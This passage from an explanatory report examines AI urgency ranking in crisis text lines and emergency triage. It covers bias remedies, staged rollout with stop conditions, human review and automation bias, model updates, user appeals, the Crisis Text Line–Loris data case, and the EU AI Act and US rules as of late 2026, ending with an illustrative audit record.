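The simplest remedy is to hide the patient's sex, race or name from the system. In the EQUITRIAGE audit, this cut Gemini's share of pairs with different ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, and DeepSeek no longer favored men. But hiding a detail makes the two versions of a case identical, so the system will almost always pass a swap test afterward. It is more useful to measure how much accuracy the system loses. Gemini's agreement with the nurses' ratings barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's fell from 0.54 to 0.45, perhaps because the prompt also removed age, which often matters medically.

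Sex can also affect urgency, as in the earlier case of a possible ectopic pregnancy. Hiding it also leaves wording, ambulance arrival and any "frequent visitor" label unchanged. Hiding details makes most sense for those that clinicians agree should never affect urgency, such as a name or an insurance plan.

Telling a model to be fair has unpredictable effects. Young and Matthews told the models to base their decisions only on clinical severity. Gemini then gave the woman the less urgent level 1.10 times as often as the man, down from 1.34, with no loss of agreement. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. For Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the share of pairs with different ratings roughly tripled or quadrupled, to 34% and 38%. Aljohani and colleagues told every model they tested to ignore race, language, insurance and housing, but most still changed many ratings when those details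 appeared.

Telling the models to reason step by step reduced all five models' agreement with the nurses, and with that prompt Gemini put 93% of patients at the most urgent level. All five are older or smaller models that don't reason at length by default, so the result may not apply to the best models of late 2026. A service should test any prompt change as thoroughly as it would test a new model.

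Retraining has produced the best results so far. After Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on more than 117,000 triage cases, adding a line changed 5.3% of its ratings, down from 16.0%. A model could also achieve this by ignoring every added line, so they checked whether it still responded to added signs of real danger. The retrained model raised the urgency rating for every child having a seizure and for 90% of children in severe pain. The original model did so for 86% and 64%, respectively.

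But most of the training labels were nurses' ratings, so the model may have learned any bias in how nurses respond to parents' descriptions, and adding a line about race won't reveal that bias. A clinic that retrains a model this way should compare error rates across groups, measuring errors against what later happened to the children rather than against the nurses' ratings.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed all indications of patients' sex from the Boston records and retrained their model. The difference between men's and women's average ratings disappeared, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63. Equal averages don't prove that the model is fair, because if the men in those records were sicker on average, equal ratings would mean that the model underrated them.

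None of these audits tested group thresholds, which give a group with low sensitivity a lower cutoff. Whether they are justified depends on why the group's sensitivity is low. If 20% of the people in group B who score 10% turn out to be urgent, the scores understate their risk. The service should correct the scores and use one cutoff for everybody, so that people with equal risk get equal priority. If the scores are already calibrated, a lower cutoff puts some people in group B ahead of people in group A who are in more danger. Both methods require data on each person's group, which an anonymous text line doesn't have.

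The evidence for all these remedies comes from test cases and old records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of digital triage, and its findings on equity are projections rather than observed outcomes. No one has yet shown that a remedy shortened the wait of a group that triage had disadvantaged.

Collecting better information may help more than any of them when the gap comes from how people describe their symptoms. In the earlier example, the system found 82% of urgent people in group A and 70% in group B because more people in B wrote vaguely. If one specific follow-up question led half of the vague writers in each group to name a symptom, the figures would rise to 86% and 80%. That would help urgent people in both groups and halve the gap, without the service knowing anybody's group. Peitzman and colleagues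 similarly expect that more objective measurements and more protocols for specific complaints would reduce the disparities in hospitals.

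## Running the system with human review, appeal and legal duties

A service can run most of the audits described so far on old messages and test cases. Before launch, it must also decide how far to rely on the software at first, who can switch it off, and what to do when the software changes. It's safest to introduce ranking in stages and to write down the conditions for stopping before each stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on a system will find it hard to set a strict limit after seeing the results.

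### From silent running to regular re-audit

| Stage | What to record | What stops it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software scores messages, but staff keep the old order | Scores, waits, what counselors found, who left | Too many missed urgent people, or a kind of emergency the software never flags | Clinical lead |
| Limited use: ranking on some shifts only | The same, plus how often staff overrule the software | Serious harm to someone with a low rating, or longer waits for urgent people | Clinical lead and a reviewer from outside the project |
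| Full use | Weekly waits, flags, departures and complaints | Any of the above, or an unexplained jump in flags | Shift supervisor can stop it, but only the clinical lead can restart it |
| Re-audit every quarter and after major changes | Accuracy, exaggeration, bias and human review | Results beyond limits set in advance | A panel that includes someone who has used the service |

The text line from earlier sections gets about 3,900 contacts a month, 390 of them urgent. A month of silent running would measure the software's sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. The service can also replay the month's arrivals in ranked order to estimate how long each person would have waited. But silent running can't show how staff would respond to flags or whether people would start to write differently.

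It also raises an ethical problem, because the software may flag a message about an overdose while it sits unread in the old queue. A clinician who isn't answering texts can watch the few highest-scoring messages and step in. The service should log these cases and leave them out when it compares waiting times.

In limited use, the service can switch the ranking on for randomly chosen shifts, which can expose common problems but can't rule out rare ones. Sixty ranked eight-hour shifts would bring about 2,600 contacts, of which about 2,150 would get a low rating. If none of those people came to serious harm while waiting, the true rate could still be as high as one in 700, because the upper 95% limit after no events in n cases is about 3/n.

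Once the system is in full use, stopping it should be easier than starting it. A supervisor who finds two urgent people at the bottom of the queue at 3 a.m. should be able to return to arrival order without anyone's permission, and staff should practice switching back. The developer should see the results at every stage but have no vote.

### How human review fails

Many services promise that a person makes the final decision. That protects users only if the person catches the software's mistakes. Suppose the software misses 20% of urgent people, and a reviewer who read the same messages alone would also miss 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4% of urgent people. If the reviewer accepts half of the software's low ratings without considering them, both miss 12%.

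Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that advises clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes two forms, following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It warns that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. On a ranked text line, failing to act is probably the more dangerous form, since a person the system misses has no flag.

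One remedy is to hide the software's rating until the reviewer has made their own, at least for a sample of messages. Another is to plant test messages with deliberately wrong ratings and count how many the reviewers correct. These test messages belong on a review screen, because in the live queue they would keep real people waiting. If reviewers correct 28 of 40, their true rate is probably between 53% and 83%, which is enough to show that the service can't rely on them to catch wrong ratings.

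Staff may also ignore alerts. Suppose they act on 95% of alerts when about half are right, but on only 60% when one in ten is right. A system with 80% sensitivity and the more accurate alerts then leads to action for 76% of urgent people, while one with 95% sensitivity and the less accurate alerts leads to action for 57%. Automatic ordering avoids this problem because nobody has to notice a flag. A supervisor does have to notice an alert, so the software should send it to someone else if the supervisor hasn't acknowledged it within a few minutes.

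Reviewers who see only flagged messages can correct false flags but not misses. If the developer retrains the software on their corrections, it learns to flag fewer people, and nobody sees the additional misses. If the developer mixes some unflagged messages into the reviewers' pile without marking them, reviewers can correct misses too, and they can't assume that every message they read was flagged.

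Reviewers need the time and freedom to disagree. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation, busy staff will agree. Managers who treat every override as an error will get fewer overrides. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) reports interviews with 28 managers and counselors at crisis lines in Missouri. Counselors sometimes exceeded recommended call limits or adapted safety plans because the standard measures didn't fit the caller. Open management helped keep up morale as new measures were introduced. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that overrides can be evidence of a poor rule as well as of poor compliance.

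### When the model, the demand or the users change

If a text line builds on another company's model, that model may change overnight. The FDA raised the same concern in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to updates to a third party's model, for example through contracts and technical controls.

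A contract can fix the model version and require notice of any change. The service can also run the same set of messages through the system every day. Suppose the set has 200 urgent messages, of which the old version flagged 170. The new version flags 164, missing 12 that the old one flagged and catching 6 that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the totals don't prove that the new version is worse. Staff should still read the 12 newly missed messages, because if eight of them are about drug overdoses, the service has found a serious fault. After a major update, the new version should run alongside the old one, without its output being used, before it replaces it.

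A surge in demand can look like a fault in the software. Suppose a celebrity's death doubles the number of people who text, but the number of urgent people stays the same. The base rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the share of flagged people who are urgent falls from 47% to 30%, even though the software works as well as before. The service should check sensitivity before changing anything.

The more immediate danger is that the queue of unflagged people keeps growing while more people write than the counselor can help. The service should decide in advance at what load it will call in more staff, and who will read the bottom of the queue until they arrive.

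Changes in who uses the service are harder to notice. If the text line starts serving a university or advertises in a second language, the overall figures may hardly change. Staff can track the mix of languages, message length and the distribution of scores. When a new group appears, a person can read its messages as they arrive until the service has reviewed enough of that group's urgent cases to trust the software's ratings for it.

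### What to tell users, and how they can object

People in crisis won't read a long notice, so the first automatic reply should be short. It could read: "Software reads your first message so we can reach people in immediate danger sooner. A person will answer you. If you can't wait, text NOW." A linked page can explain which kinds of danger raise priority, how the service uses messages, and when it may call an ambulance or the police. Disclosing these calls may make some people more guarded, but first learning about them when the police arrive would damage trust far more.

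Someone who texts "NOW" shouldn't have to give a reason. A staff member should read the message within five minutes, change the rating if necessary, and move the person up if in doubt. The request shouldn't move them to the front automatically, because everyone would soon learn to send it. Whatever the outcome, staff should tell the person that somebody has read the message, roughly how long the wait will be, and where they can get help sooner.

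If 8 in 100 people ask for this and the counselor spends 30 seconds on each, the average wait on the text line rises by about four minutes. Someone with an urgent need whom the software missed could wait an hour and a half less.

People should also be able to complain afterward. A staff member who wasn't on the shift can read the whole conversation, tell the person whether the rating was wrong, and say what the service has changed. But people who play down their danger are unlikely to complain, so a low number of complaints is no evidence that the ratings are right. The service still has to search unflagged messages for urgent cases it missed.

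Under the approach favored in the earlier discussion of gaming, a service publishes the kinds of danger that raise priority but keeps the exact phrases and weights private. The queue formula can be used to estimate how much exaggeration the service could tolerate in return. Suppose the published list prompts one more in every ten urgent people to mention their danger, so that sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. For every 100 contacts, about 29 more non-urgent people could then get flagged by exaggerating before the average urgent wait returned to 30 minutes. At that point, the average wait for unflagged people would have risen from 106 minutes to 157. Publishing the list is therefore worth trying, with a check on flags before and after. An outside auditor can examine the private details under a confidentiality agreement.

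### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A service that ranks people by urgency must keep their very private messages, and it may be tempted to use them for other purposes. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymized conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company that had grown out of the charity. Loris used insights from the data to develop software for customer service agents. The charity owned part of Loris, which had pledged to share some of its revenue with the charity.

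Crisis Text Line answered that it had removed identifying details and disclosed the arrangement in its terms. Critics replied that a person thinking about suicide can't meaningfully agree to lengthy terms, and that detailed stories may identify someone even without a name. Within days, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

There is a reasonable case for using conversations to improve the line itself, since future texters benefit and a ranking system can't be audited without those conversations. Using them to sell better customer service doesn't have that justification, even if some of the money returns to the charity. Data sharing may also make the ranking less accurate, because the software will miss people in danger if fear of sharing leads them not to mention it. A service can reduce the risk by keeping messages only for care and auditing, forbidding suppliers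 to train other products on them, setting a deletion date and publishing a list of everyone who receives them.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating emergency calls, setting priorities for ambulances and other emergency services, and triaging emergency patients. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). The later date applies to medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor.

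From then on, an organization that uses a high-risk system must keep its logs, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and have competent people oversee it. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Systems already in service are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), an alert that a waiting call may be life-threatening is high-risk even if a human decides what to do about it. A chatbot that assesses the urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services is also high-risk. Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not, provided it doesn't classify the call. Scheduling medical appointments isn't high-risk either, so it's unclear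 whether a clinic inbox that mixes appointment requests with emergencies is covered. The guidelines aren't binding. A simple word list written by hand may not count as AI under the Act, so a service could avoid these duties by using one, even though it works less well.

Besides point 5(d), the provision on emergencies, the rules on public benefits also cover ranking. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists software that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency among the high-risk uses under these rules.

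The amendment makes bias audits easier by allowing organizations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data won't do. They must restrict access to the data, keep it within the organization and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Clinics that want to combine results for small groups would therefore have to share counts instead of records.

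In the US, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) limits what a hospital can do with a low rating. The federal regulation (eCFR) requires a hospital with an emergency department to give anyone who comes there an appropriate medical screening examination, carried out by someone the hospital has determined to be qualified. According to the California Hospital Association's *EMTALA and EMS* (2024), triage doesn't count as this examination, and failure to provide a proper one featured in 75% of federal enforcement actions over the previous three years. Software may help decide who is examined first, but a hospital can't send someone home on the basis of the software's level 5 rating.

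The anti-discrimination rule that HHS, the US health department, issued in 2024 covers health programs that receive federal money. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, these programs must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI or other patient care decision support tools. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force. A hospital that finds a gap between men and women in its triage ratings therefore still has a duty to act on it.

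Whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device depends partly on the urgency of the decisions it supports. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA considers urgent decisions to leave too little time for that review. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may avoid regulation as a device, while software that predicts one in the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

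The exemption also covers only advice to professionals, such as nurses, psychologists and clinical social workers. Unlicensed volunteers don't qualify, so a crisis line that relies on them couldn't use the exemption. It's unclear whether ordering a crisis line's queue is a medical purpose, and Covington finds that the August discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices.

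That paper also discusses whether more uncertainty before approval might be acceptable in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. This would be risky for urgency ranking, because the people most likely to be harmed are those with low ratings, who may leave without telling anyone. Silent running can reveal many mistaken low ratings before anyone depends on the ranking.

The table shows how these laws would probably apply to different services.

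| | Emergency-department software | Crisis text line | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, once they apply | Yes, if it sorts contacts for an emergency service | Probably not, unless someone offers it for emergency triage |
| EMTALA | The hospital must examine every patient regardless of rating | No | No |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Yes, if the hospital receives federal money | Probably, if its health program does | Only when a covered organization uses it in care |
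| FDA device rules | Probably | Unclear | Not at present |

General chatbots are mostly outside these laws, which apply based on what a product is for or who uses it. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, and that commercial chatbots were outside the agency's purview. Yet under the agency's guidance, software that gives patients medical recommendations is a device. A company that advertised its chatbot for deciding who needs an ambulance would find it much harder to argue that the rules don't apply.

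In the EU, a hospital that sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients could take on the legal duties of the system's provider. The chatbot company would then have to supply the hospital with technical information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one.

### A sample audit record

This record covers an invented quarter in which the text line received 12,000 contacts. The software flagged 2,040 people. The operator set the limits before launch.

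| Measure | This quarter | Change if | Withdraw if | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known urgent people flagged | 960 of 1,200 (80%) | Below 75% | Below 60% | Continue |
| Flagged people who were urgent | 47% | Below 30% | 10% or less, the base rate | Continue |
| Average wait, flagged | 11 min | Over 15 min | Over 90 min, the wait before ranking | Continue |
| Wait exceeded by one in ten unflagged people | 4 h 20 min | Over 4 h | Over 8 h | Change |
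| Unflagged people who left | 19%, up from 14% | Up more than 3 points | Up more than 10 points | Change |
| Urgent people flagged, Spanish and English | 64% and 81% | Gap over 10 points | Gap persists after two fixes | Change |
| Urgent test messages that lost their flag when the writer played down the danger | 9 of 100 | Over 10 | Over 30 | Continue |
| Planted errors that reviewers corrected | 28 of 40 (70%) | Below 80% | Below 50% | Change |
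| Typical time to read a "NOW" request | 4 min | Over 5 min | Over 30 min | Continue |
| Serious harm after a low rating | None known | Any case: pause and investigate | Second case with the same cause | Continue |

The operator should keep the system but change how it runs. A bilingual counselor can read Spanish messages on arrival, and reviewers can rate messages before they see the software's score. Someone should also reread every unflagged message after an hour, and the line needs another counselor at its busiest times.

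The most worrying figure is the 19% of unflagged people who left, about 1,900 people. The 80% sensitivity doesn't include them, because no counselor learned how urgent they were. Suppose staff write back to a random sample, 90 reply, and 4 of those were urgent. If the same share applies to everyone who left, the software missed another 84 urgent people, and its sensitivity is 75%. Because the sample is small, the sensitivity could plausibly be from 68% to 78%. The people who didn't reply may also have been worse off than those who did. The panel should treat sensitivity as close to the limit for change, follow up with more of the people who left, and repeat the audit after one month instead of three.
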